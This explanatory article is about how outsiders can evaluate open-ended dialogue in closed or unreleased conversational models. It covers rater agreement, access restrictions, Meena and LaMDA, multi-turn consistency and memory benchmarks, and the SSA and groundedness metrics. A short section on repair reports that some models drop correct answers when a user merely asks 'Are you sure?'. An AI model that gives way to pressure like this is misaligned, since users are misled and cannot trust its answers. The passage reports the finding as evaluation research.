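# Evaluating Open-Ended Dialogue in Conversational Models That Outsiders Cannot Use

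## Conversational models that outsiders cannot use

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. A conversational model is a language model that a developer has built or adapted to hold a dialogue with a person, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Open-ended dialogue, which researchers often call open-domain dialogue, is conversation with no fixed topic, no task to finish and no single correct reply, such as a chat about one's week that drifts to tennis. Booking a table by chat is not open-ended, because there is a task to finish.

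Developers often report how well a conversational model talks before outsiders can use it, and sometimes outsiders never can. Readers of such a report cannot check its claims by talking to the model themselves. How much they can still find out depends on how people grade conversation in general and on how closed the model is.

### Why conversation is hard to grade

An opening like "I had a rough day" has hundreds of good replies. Researchers call this the one-to-many property, the subject of *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (2025). The simplest kind of test, which compares the model's reply with a stored correct answer, doesn't work here because a good reply may share no words with the stored one.

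The quality of a reply also depends on earlier turns (a turn is one party's message). "I have two sisters" is a fine answer to a question about family, but a bad one if the speaker claimed ten turns earlier to be an only child. A grader who sees only the last exchange will miss the contradiction. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, which announced Google's chatbot Meena, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) counted this kind of inconsistency among the main faults of existing chatbots.

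Then there are the graders themselves. A rater is a person who reads a reply or a whole conversation and labels it, and raters disagree a lot. Inter-rater agreement measures how often independent raters give the same label. Some versions correct for the agreement that luck alone would produce. The best known, Cohen's kappa, compares two raters:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every turn, and kappa averaged 0.33. If there were only two labels and raters used them equally often, they would agree on about two items in three at that kappa, compared with one in two by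 chance. All five raters agreed on roughly a quarter of the items.

Raters may agree more easily on whole dialogues. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) describes conversations that computer science students held with chatbots. Five raters gave the same overall quality rating to 45% of them, and four of the five agreed on another 25%. The paper calls this substantial agreement, which it is for this field, but only three raters agreed on the remaining 30%.

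Better raters would not remove all of the disagreement. *GrowLoop* (2026) used a fixed panel of experts and got unanimous ratings on only about half of the replies. In one of its examples, one rater finds a brief reply cold and another finds it suitably restrained, and neither is mistaken. *GrowLoop* therefore separates replies on which people agree from those on which they reasonably differ. An evaluation method has to match the raters on the first kind, but only has to fall within the range of their opinions on the second. A single published score for conversation does not show this split, and different raters could have produced a different score from the same conversations.

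Raters can judge a model's replies through static or interactive evaluation. In a static evaluation, the model replies to a fixed set of conversation openings and raters judge those replies. In an interactive evaluation, people talk with the model live, and they or others judge what it wrote. Static evaluation gives every model the same openings and is easy to repeat, but it doesn't test how well a model continues a conversation shaped by its own earlier replies. *Toward Open-Domain Chatbots* describes how Google evaluated Meena in both ways. Both methods need a running model to generate the replies, but anyone who has the resulting text can rate it again.

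### Degrees of closure

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them can run it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, uses "open weights" for models whose weights anyone may download, and "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a current open-weight model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.56 terabytes, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) puts its benchmark scores close to those of leading Western models. An outsider who can afford the computers to run K3 can hold any conversation with it, any number of times, and be sure that the model has not changed in between. Even Moonshot lacked enough computers to meet demand, and it stopped taking new subscriptions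 three days after unveiling K3, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, is a closed model: the company keeps the weights and lets the public use the model through a service. Outsiders can still talk to it, which for a test of conversation is most of what they need. But Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe several ways in which a service undermines a test:

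- The developer can change the model behind an unchanged name, or retire it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had one version in March 2023 and another that June, and scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% from one to the other. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available.
- The user talks to a whole product, including hidden instructions and filters, and cannot tell what the model alone contributed.
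- The service returns text and withholds the probabilities behind it, which some kinds of test need.

The hidden instructions matter less to someone who only wants to know how the product converses, since they are part of what every user gets. Changes between versions still matter just as much. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that outsiders can evaluate a closed model "only in principle" until providers offer fixed versions and keep them available.

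Some closed models go only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The arrangement began in April 2026 with about 50 partners for an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and Anthropic extended it to about 150 more that June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. The two may well behave alike in small talk, but people outside the programme cannot check this. Partners can lose access too. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 for a time, and restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government approved.

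The public cannot use unreleased models at all. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad set of new results from an internal model that the company was still working to release. Outsiders could check many of them without the model because OpenAI also published proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Conversational ability has no equivalent check. One good transcript proves that a model can produce one good conversation, but no published text can settle by itself how well the model usually talks with new people.

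### Why developers withhold models

Developers most readily cite safety as their reason for restricting access, and safety covers two different worries. Anthropic restricts Mythos because strangers might use it to build cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. Google's worry about Meena in 2020 was more about what the model itself might say to strangers, and Adiwardana and Luong cited its safety and bias.

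Cost is another reason, since every conversation with a large model uses expensive hardware, as Moonshot found. Competition is a third, because companies protect their advantages, and Michaelov and colleagues note that this has made information about commercial models scarcer. Some models are also unfinished. Google has been testing AMIE, which interviews patients about their symptoms, for years, and *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) still presents it as a research system.

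These motives overlap, and outsiders can rarely tell which one led a company to withhold its model. For example, a company that withholds a model for sound safety reasons also avoids unflattering comparisons.

### Meena and LaMDA

Google set the pattern in January 2020, when it announced its chatbot Meena without a public demonstration. Adiwardana and Luong reported that Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 341 gigabytes of social media conversation, beat existing chatbots by large margins on a measure Google had devised and was approaching human performance. The press went further, as in MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*. Google said it might share the model with researchers in the coming months, but never released it.

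LaMDA, a later Google model, became famous in June 2022, when the company suspended an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had disclosed conversations with it and believed it was sentient. Loukides (2022), in *“Sentience” is the Wrong Question*, thought the real issue was access rather than sentience. Very few people could try LaMDA, and the examples in circulation were mostly cherry-picked, so both the fear and the excitement rested at least as much on fantasy as on the model. Loukides considered possible motives for the secrecy (intellectual property, liability, public alarm) and called them irrelevant, because the public was equally uninformed whichever applied. Google began to give the public access that August. *Google has opened up the waitlist to talk to its experimental AI* describes an app, for US users only, that offered conversations with LaMDA 2, the successor to the model people had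 argued about.

### The Pandorabots dispute

Rival developers had the most concrete grievance. Pandorabots, a small company, ran a chatbot called Kuki, formerly Mitsuku, which Steve Worswick had built as a hobby from handwritten rules. It had five times won the Loebner Prize, a contest in which chatbots try to pass for human. Anyone could chat with it on a website, and other companies could connect their own software to it. Google could therefore include it in the comparison with Meena, and Facebook could compare it with its own 2020 chatbot, BlenderBot.

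VentureBeat reported that year that Pandorabots could not evaluate Meena in return. Google had not released Meena. Facebook had published BlenderBot, but the large version would have cost Pandorabots $20,000 to use, so the company used a small one. Adiwardana and Luong had thanked Worswick and Pandorabots' chief executive, Lauren Kunze, for comments on a draft of the Meena paper, but Worswick complained in the BBC's *Robot Bores* that Google "wouldn't let anyone talk to" the chatbot.

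In October 2020 Pandorabots staged a "Bot Battle", in which Kuki and Facebook's BlenderBot talked to each other around the clock for two weeks while viewers voted on a live stream. Kuki took 79% of the votes. This is weak evidence. Pandorabots chose the format and entered its own product, which is roughly what it accused the large companies of doing with their metrics. Viewers were also judging conversations between two programs, whereas the disputed claims were about talking with people. Facebook had not approved BlenderBot's entry and told the BBC that it was unclear which version was running.

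Kunze's complaint is more convincing than the contest was. Rivals could measure the weaknesses of any chatbot open to the public and publish them, while companies that kept their chatbots closed chose their own measures and opponents. Kunze wanted a competition under rules all sides had agreed on. One large company, which she would not name, agreed to talk, but Google and OpenAI ignored the invitation.

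### Five kinds of evidence

What outsiders can use to judge a closed model comes in five kinds, which differ mainly in who controls the conversations.

**The developer's report** may be a paper, a blog post or a system card (some developers say "model card"), which sets out a model's abilities, risks and test results. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages and was the first the company had published for a model it was not selling. But even in a long report, the developer chooses the tests, the raters and the rival models, and decides what to publish.

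**Published conversation logs** give the full text of what the model and its partners wrote. Google published some of Meena's. Readers can rate the replies again, look for contradictions and check whether the replies support the reported score, but they cannot ask a new question, and they may not know which conversations the developer left out. Michelle Zhou, who ran the chatbot company Juji, told VentureBeat that judging a chatbot from transcripts was like judging food by the chef's description on the menu. That comparison is a little harsh, since a transcript records what the model really wrote.

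In **another party's test**, someone other than the developer chooses the conversations and raters, and reaches the model through its weights, a public service or a partner's access. The reader then has to ask, as with the Bot Battle, which version the tester ran and what the tester stood to gain.

**Supervised access** lets chosen outsiders use a model under the developer's conditions. Some developers now host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company. Patients have had more limited supervised access. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients at a Boston clinic chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat through screen sharing and could stop it if, for example, the patient became distressed or seemed at risk of harm. No physician needed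 to stop a chat.

Physicians and patients both rated AMIE's conversations on four of the same points, including empathy, and the physicians gave higher marks on all four. The patients' marks were also lower than those from actors who had played patients in earlier AMIE studies, so testing with real patients gave the developers information that testing with actors had not. The study's conditions affected the result too. Patients knew they were being watched, which Brodeur and colleagues think probably discouraged them from trying to provoke mistakes, and the study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone without a suitable computer. Google staff helped run the study and write it up, so it was not an independent test.

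**A sealed test** runs the model on the tester's questions inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read and whose running code others can verify. The developer keeps the weights secret, the tester keeps the questions secret, and only the result they agreed on leaves the enclave. This is awkward for open-ended dialogue because human raters have to read the replies, so either some of the conversation leaves the enclave or a program inside it does the grading.

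## Turning a claim about open-ended conversation into a test

When Google announced Meena, Adiwardana and Luong described the goal of such research as a chatbot that can "chat about virtually anything a user wants". Nobody can test this claim as it stands, because no number of good conversations would prove it, and a developer could dismiss any bad one as an exception allowed by the word "virtually". To make the claim testable, the developer has to state which kinds of conversation the model can hold, with whom, for how long, how well, and compared with what. The developer also has to say what result would prove the claim wrong.

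The kinds of conversation are the hardest part. Talking about "anything" involves more than covering many topics. *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (Skantze and Doğruöz, 2023) points out that people can talk about one topic for very different purposes. Two people might discuss Paris because one has just been there, because one wants advice on what to see, or because they are planning a trip together. Each of these is a different speech event. A model that chats pleasantly about Paris, tennis and soup may have covered only one speech event.

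### Told to chat, people make small talk

The term comes from the communication researchers Daena Goldsmith and Leslie Baxter. In 1996 they published a list of speech events drawn from 903 diary entries, in which 48 university students had logged a week of their conversations. The list includes gossip, complaining, breaking bad news, making plans and asking a favour.

Doğruöz and Skantze (2021), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, used this list to classify conversations that Google had published from its evaluation of Meena. Google had not told its paid testers what to discuss. Each conversation began with a greeting from Meena and then ran for 14 to 28 turns. Google had also paired people with each other under nearly the same conditions to see how humans would score. Two annotators independently assigned a main speech event to each of the first 50 conversations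 with Meena and the first 50 between people, adding a second event if one seemed necessary.

Both annotators called 44 of the 50 Meena conversations and 49 of the 50 conversations between people small talk. Of the other six Meena conversations, they agreed that one was joking around, disagreed about three, and gave no label to two that resembled a Turing test, in which a person tries to work out whether their partner is a machine. The most common second label was "getting to know someone", which at least one annotator gave to 14 of the Meena conversations and 30 of the human ones.

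Skantze and Doğruöz attribute the small talk to a lack of common ground rather than to the machine. Common ground is what two speakers know or assume they share, including why they are talking. Google paired its employees at random, so they had even less in common ground than strangers at a bus stop, who both know that they are passing the time. Few people break bad news to a stranger who has just typed "Hi!", or ask the stranger for a favour. Skantze and Doğruöz call this the open-domain paradox, because a tester who removes every restriction gets a narrower range of conversation.

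The result is a little less surprising given how broadly the annotators defined small talk. Their definition, talk to pass the time and avoid being rude, fits almost any friendly chat between strangers with nothing to do. Doğruöz and Skantze also did not try a different instruction with Meena, so the shortness of the conversations may have contributed. Either way, Google's figures for Meena describe how well it made small talk and are no evidence of how it would have handled a quarrel or a decision.

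A model can also be narrow in the opposite direction. Skantze and Doğruöz found in 2023 that ChatGPT answered factual questions and helped with writing, but when they asked about its favourite sport, it replied that it could not have one.

### BlenderBot in sixteen kinds of conversation

Doğruöz and Skantze could not get access to Meena, so they ran their second study on a 2.7-billion-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot. They chose 16 speech events that two strangers could plausibly have in a text chat. One tester held each kind of conversation once with BlenderBot and once with a human partner. The tester had to keep pursuing the purpose of the conversation even when the replies stopped making sense. The human partner did not know what the study was about and was told to cooperate and to treat each conversation as the first.

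The researchers then tidied up spelling and capitals, and showed the conversations in pairs to judges, presenting both partners as chatbots. Five judges rated each pair, and ten took part in all. The method was a variant of ACUTE-Eval, in which people compare two whole conversations. The judges decided which partner was more coherent, which sounded more human and which they would rather have a long conversation with, on a scale from −3 (definitely BlenderBot) to 3 (definitely the human). These are the average ratings:

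| Kind of conversation | More coherent | More human | Preferred for a long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Recent events | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Asking a favour | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Relationship talk | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Breaking bad news | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Giving instructions | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Talking about problems | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Recapping the day | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
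| Making up | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Small talk | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Making plans | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Joking around | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Decision-making | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Complaining | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Gossip | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Persuading | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The human won in almost every category, and only persuasion came close to a draw. Judges complained that BlenderBot changed the subject abruptly. In one conversation the tester offered to teach it a recipe for lentil soup, beginning with two cups of lentils. BlenderBot said it would love that, then asked whether the tester had a favourite recipe to share, and finally said it didn't want the recipe.

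Facebook's own evaluation rated BlenderBot about level with people. Doğruöz and Skantze suggest that this was because Facebook tested little besides small talk, and that the chatbot did much worse across a wider range of conversations. Their own ratings do not really support this. Small talk is close to the average of the 16 kinds of conversation on all three questions, so BlenderBot was rated about as far below the human there as elsewhere. Something other than the kind of conversation must explain part of the gap between the two evaluations. One possibility is the human partner, whom the researchers had told to cooperate.

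The study was a small pilot in which one tester had each kind of conversation once with BlenderBot and once with a human partner. BlenderBot took about 30 seconds to reply, so the tester knew which partner was the machine and may have treated it differently. BlenderBot also dates from 2020, so we can't infer anything about current models from the scores. The procedure of giving the tester a purpose and reporting each kind of conversation separately is still worth keeping. One drawback, according to Skantze and Doğruöz, is that paid testers would be acting out a favour or a quarrel without caring much about the outcome.

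To avoid the tester's bias, Doğruöz and Skantze proposed stopping a conversation between two people partway, having the chatbot write the next reply, and asking judges to compare it with the person's actual reply. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* uses a similar method on a much larger scale. Professional writers produced conversations in settings such as tutoring, customer service, life advice and debate, and models supplied candidate replies at every turn of about 800 conversations. No tester can steer these conversations, but the method has the same limits as any static evaluation.

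### What a first meeting misses

All of these conversations are short. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* justifies this by noting that conversations in human-written datasets average 9.3 turns and rarely exceed 20. That is a reason to include plenty of short conversations in a test, though the lengths partly reflect what researchers asked for, as Google did with Meena. Someone who talks with a model for an hour, or comes back to it every day, also needs to know things about it that short conversations don't show.

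**Consistency over many turns.** The best-known evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), in which Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split 600 tasks into pieces. A user would normally give a model each of these tasks, such as writing code or solving a maths problem, in one message. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a language model playing the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one further fact per turn.

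Laban and colleagues ran 15 models through each task ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations in all. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the models got the whole task at once. GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell from 93 to 46 out of 100. When the models got all the pieces in a single list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. Two turns were enough to lower scores. Models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and build on their own wrong answers.

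To find out whether the models had become less able or merely less reliable, Laban and colleagues looked at the spread of scores S over the ten runs of each task:

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. On average, a model's good and bad runs on the same task differed by about 50 points, which is another reason not to judge a model by a single good transcript.

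These tasks are not open-ended dialogue, and Laban and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to creative work. They found one exception, translation, where scores hardly changed because a model can translate a few sentences at a time without revising the earlier ones. Small talk may be similar, since each reply can mostly stand alone and people tolerate a change of subject. Planning a holiday together is more like the snowball problem, because a new fact can force changes to everything decided so far. If so, a test made up of small talk would miss the effect almost entirely.

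Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a 33% drop when the test was repeated in early 2026, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to models misunderstanding what users mean, rather than to a lack of ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained fairly small models to recover 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. The weakness therefore seems fixable, so an outsider cannot assume that a closed model has it, or that its developer has trained it away.

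A model can score much lower on whole conversations than on single requests without getting worse as the conversation goes on. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on dialogues that each contained a vague first request and two follow-ups that depended on it. The best model handled 69.6% of single requests but only 39.8% of complete dialogues. If each request independently had a 69.6% chance of success, all three would succeed only about 34% of the time. Better evidence of a decline is that all nine models did worse on the follow-ups than on the first request.

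Storytelling is closer to open-ended dialogue. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested whether models could keep an interactive story consistent with what they had already established. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, got through 20 turns without a contradiction in 42% of its runs. Only 3.5% of all runs reached 100 turns. DeepSeek-V3.2 contradicted the story sooner than GPT-5.2 on average but fulfilled more of the story's commitments, so a model can avoid contradictions without doing much of what the story requires. Rankings also varied by skill in *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), which has 209 Chinese tasks of 12 to 76 turns. GPT-5.5 led overall, but different models led on the six individual skills, such as remembering a restriction or working out what "it" refers to.

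**Memory across sessions.** Doğruöz and Skantze left out speech events such as catching up because BlenderBot kept no memory of past conversations. Researchers now test such memory directly. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes LongMemEval as having 500 questions, each with a history of about 48 chat sessions. Some ask for a detail the user once mentioned, and others require the model to combine information from several sessions or notice that a fact has changed. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) also checks whether models stop using outdated facts. It tests both models that read the whole history and systems that store notes and look them up later. Developers who make a claim about memory have to specify which of these two approaches they tested, because Shen, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *EvolMem* that adding a memory system does not always help. They also found that no model was best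 at every kind of memory.

Tests like LongMemEval check a model's memory by asking it questions. A friend who remembers your job interview will bring it up without being asked, but a model could answer every test question correctly and never do this.

**Repair** is how speakers fix misunderstandings, for example by saying "I meant Friday, not Thursday". In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models about 5,100 maths problems, roughly half of them unsolvable, and then questioned every answer in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its specific answer, or suggested that the answer should be 36, which was never right.

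GPT-4o kept over 99% of its correct answers to solvable problems under this pressure, but it also kept more than 70% of its wrong answers and corrected only about 5 to 10% of them. A DeepSeek model corrected 62–70% of its wrong answers to solvable problems, but after a bare "Are you sure?" it kept only 57% of its correct ones. A fair test of repair needs both kinds of answer, because testing only correct answers would make GPT-4o look reliable and testing only wrong ones would make it look stubborn. These were four-turn exchanges about maths, so the percentages will not carry over to ordinary conversation.

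### One vague claim, three testable ones

Suppose a developer launches a model with the claim that it "can talk about anything". The developer could replace this with three claims:

1. **In 16 kinds of conversation, people like talking with the model about as much as with a person.** The kinds are those in the table above. For each kind, adults who have never used the model receive a short scenario and hold 50 conversations of about 20 turns with the model and 50 with human partners. Judges who don't know which is which compare them in pairs. The claim is false if the judges prefer the human in 33 or more of the 50 pairs in at least two kinds.

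2. **The model stays as consistent as a person in long conversations.** A hundred adults each talk with the model about their own lives and plans for 60 turns, and another hundred do the same with a human partner. Annotators mark any reply that contradicts what either side said earlier. The claim is false if at least ten more of the model's conversations than of the human partners' contain such a reply.

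3. **The model remembers people and handles corrections.** A hundred adults talk with the model in five sessions over two weeks. Each one corrects a fact in the second session, and in the fourth questions something that the model has right. The comparison is the same model without access to earlier sessions. The claim is false if, by the last session, the model has lost the correction or abandoned the right answer with more than 20 people, or if it does no better than the version without memory.

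The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the developer has to fix them before collecting any conversations. The rule about two kinds in the first claim allows for luck. If judges had no preference, the human would still win 33 or more of 50 pairs about 1.6% of the time. Over 16 kinds, a model as good as a person would have nearly a one-in-four chance of failing at least once. Requiring two failures cuts that chance to about 3%. If a model had a 60% chance of losing each pair in every kind, the test would still catch it about nine times in ten.

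Google had about 100 Meena conversations of 14 to 28 turns, which are relevant to one row of the first claim. Meena would probably have failed tests of the other two claims, because Google trained it on examples with only seven turns of context.

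## Scoring a model's replies one at a time

One way to grade a conversation is to grade each of the model's replies and average the results. Google based its case for Meena on such a score, the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA). *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced both the model and the score.

### Two questions and an average

A rater reads a reply and the conversation before it, then decides whether the reply makes sense. Google told raters to use common sense and to answer no if anything seemed off, for example if the reply was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If the reply makes sense, the rater then decides whether it is specific to this conversation. For example, a reply to "I love tennis" that mentions Roger Federer is specific, while "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would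 suit dozens of other remarks.

A reply that makes no sense automatically counts as not specific, because otherwise a model could earn credit for detailed nonsense. When five people rate the same reply, the majority decides. The final score is a plain average:

SSA = (% of replies that make sense + % of replies that are specific) / 2

Each reply scores zero if it makes no sense, half a point if it makes sense but isn't specific, and one point if it makes sense and is specific.

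To show why the second question is needed, Google built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a Microsoft model that is plainly the better talker. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, while 39% of DialoGPT's were, so SSA puts the two in the right order:

- GenericBot: (70 + 0) / 2 = 35%
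- DialoGPT: (62 + 39) / 2 ≈ 51%
- People, in live chats with each other: (97 + 75) / 2 = 86%

People lost most of their points on specificity, which Adiwardana and Luong's team attributed to moments when someone lacked ideas, interest or knowledge. A model could beat the human score without being more like a person, by being specific even where a person would just say "ok". The average can also hide differences between models. The chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot both scored 56%, but Mitsuku made sense more often and Cleverbot was specific more often, so a developer should publish the percentages for sense and specificity separately.

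### Meena's results

Google's static evaluation of Meena used 1,477 fixed conversation openings of one to three turns, some of them from transcripts of the Loebner Prize. Some openings were used to check for a consistent personality. For example, "I don't like movies" does not count as sensible if the same speaker has just said they like science fiction films. In the interactive evaluation, people held 100 live conversations of 14 to 28 turns with each model. Half the turns were the model's, which gave at least 700 replies to label per model.

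In live conversation, the basic version of Meena scored 72% and the full version 79%. Both generated 20 candidate replies at each turn and sent the most probable one. A change in how the full version generated its candidates added two points. The other five came from a handwritten rule that discarded any candidate too similar to an earlier turn. The rule was a patch for one conspicuous fault, repetition, which set in towards the end of about a third of the basic version's live conversations. In one, Meena kept saying that it would love to go to Japan, even after the person accused it of lying.

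Adiwardana and colleagues evaluated the basic version of Meena seven times with each method, and the scores had a standard deviation of two points in the static evaluation and one in the interactive evaluation. Chance variation in the replies is therefore unlikely to explain the seven-point gap between the full version and people. The difference in how replies were labelled may explain some of it. Five independent raters voted on each human reply, whereas the people who chatted with Meena labelled its replies themselves. Majority voting raises scores that are already high. If every reply had a 90% chance of satisfying any given rater, a single rater would produce a score of about 90% and a majority of five about 99%.

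Few developers repeat an evaluation seven times. Most calculate the margin of error from the number of replies, which is risky because replies in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, as they did in the conversation about Japan. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) recommends resampling whole conversations instead. For Meena, an analyst would draw 100 conversations at random from the 100 collected, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the score varies.

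### How far the raters agreed

In the static evaluations, raters agreed on sensibleness 76% of the time and on specificity 66% of the time. Google also reported Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but works with any number of raters:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often raters disagreed, and D_e is how often they would have disagreed by chance. Alpha was 0.42 for sensibleness, where raters disagreed 24% of the time, compared with about 41% by chance. It was 0.30 for specificity, where they disagreed 34% of the time, compared with about 49% by chance.

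A single label is therefore weak evidence about a single reply. An average over hundreds of replies is much steadier because many disagreements cancel out, but a difference in strictness between groups of raters does not. When Google evaluated the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, crowd workers found 45% of its replies sensible, while four Google volunteers who labelled 25 of the same conversations put the figure at 53%. Those 25 conversations may have been better than the rest, but a reader comparing SSA scores from two studies should expect differences of this size from the raters alone.

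Google also asked raters directly whether replies seemed human-like, and chatbots with higher SSA scored better. Across versions of Meena, SSA correlated closely with perplexity.

### Empathy, truth and the whole conversation

Suppose someone writes that they just failed an exam, and the model asks whether it was the chemistry one. The reply makes sense and is specific, so it earns full marks on the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA), although a friend would have offered sympathy first. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged that SSA does not cover empathy.

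The score only partly measures whether replies are true. Raters were supposed to reject factually wrong replies, but they relied on common sense, which is usually not enough to spot a false statement that sounds plausible.

SSA also has no label for the conversation as a whole. A model could ask a friendly, specific question after every message and score very well without contributing anything. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) found a similar problem in a fairly small model, which had the best averages on several reply-level measures but lagged behind on using earlier context and giving the conversation a natural course. Models in the test wrote short, natural messages while losing track of earlier facts, and repeatedly asking what happened next was often a sign of poor planning. Adiwardana and colleagues also noted that greetings and goodbyes may have weighed too heavily in Google's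 short live conversations.

The gap in empathy is the easiest to fill. Phy, Zhao and Aizawa (2020), in *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, turned Google's rule into a general formula:

score = a·U + b·S + c·S·L

U is whether the reply is understandable, S is whether it makes sense, and L is any further quality that the evaluator cares about. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. Because L is multiplied by S, it counts only when the reply makes sense. SSA is the case where a is 0, b and c are each one half, and L is specificity. Phy and colleagues replaced specificity with empathy, and their automatic version of the score picked out empathetic replies better than the other automatic measures they tried. The formula doesn't determine which quality to use or how to weight it, so developers who use it have to choose both before the test.

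### LaMDA's extra measures

Google had found SSA insufficient by 2022. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) reported that 92.3% of LaMDA's replies made sense. They gave the example of a model that, when asked how to throw a ball, answers that you pick it up and then throw it, which is sensible and specific but unhelpful.

They first added a third question, about whether the reply was interesting. Raters answered yes if the reply would catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful. As before, a reply had to pass the earlier questions first, and at least three of five raters had to agree. LaMDA scored higher on interestingness than the crowd workers Google had asked to write replies for comparison. Thoppilan and colleagues warned that the workers may be a weak baseline because they had little training and no incentive to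 write well.

The second addition was safety. Google drew up a list of objectives, such as avoiding harmful suggestions and unfair bias, and three raters checked each reply against all of them. A reply passed only if, for each objective, at least two raters found no violation. The test used 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a violation.

Groundedness, the third, deals with truth, or at least with whether a claim has a source:

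groundedness = replies whose claims a reliable source supports / replies that make claims about the world

informativeness = replies whose claims a reliable source supports / all replies

If 40 of a model's 100 replies make claims and sources support the claims in 30 of those replies, groundedness is 75% and informativeness is 30%. A reader needs both numbers, because a model that makes only one claim is 100% grounded if sources support it. LaMDA's groundedness was 73.2%, well below that of crowd workers who could look things up. Claims about an invented personal life, such as having baked three cakes last week, did not count.

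One of Google's examples shows what this measure adds. In a chat about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft included the claim that she had influenced Miró. The draft was sensible, specific and quite interesting, but Miró's career was over before her first solo exhibition. LaMDA then ran a search and replaced the claim with a sourced one about her background in Japanese flower arranging.

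These measures were an improvement, but Google had also trained LaMDA on raters' labels for the same qualities. The model predicted how raters would label its candidate replies, discarded the unsafe ones and sent the remaining reply with the highest predicted quality. Its higher scores are therefore weaker evidence about qualities that Google did not train for. Google also measured quality on the same 1,477 short openings as before, which left long conversations untested.

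### Labelling specific faults

If a rater marks a reply as not making sense, the developer still doesn't know what went wrong. ABC-Eval, which Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) introduced in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, breaks the judgement down into 16 yes-or-no labels for each reply. The rater records whether the reply contradicts something the chatbot said earlier, misremembers what the user said, ignores the last message, gets a fact wrong, violates common sense or reacts badly to someone's emotions. A few labels record other behaviour, such as following up on the user's ideas.

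Raters had to qualify for each group of labels by labelling three practice conversations. After each one, they saw their mistakes with an explanation. For most groups, anyone who made mistakes on three or more turns of the last conversation could not take part.

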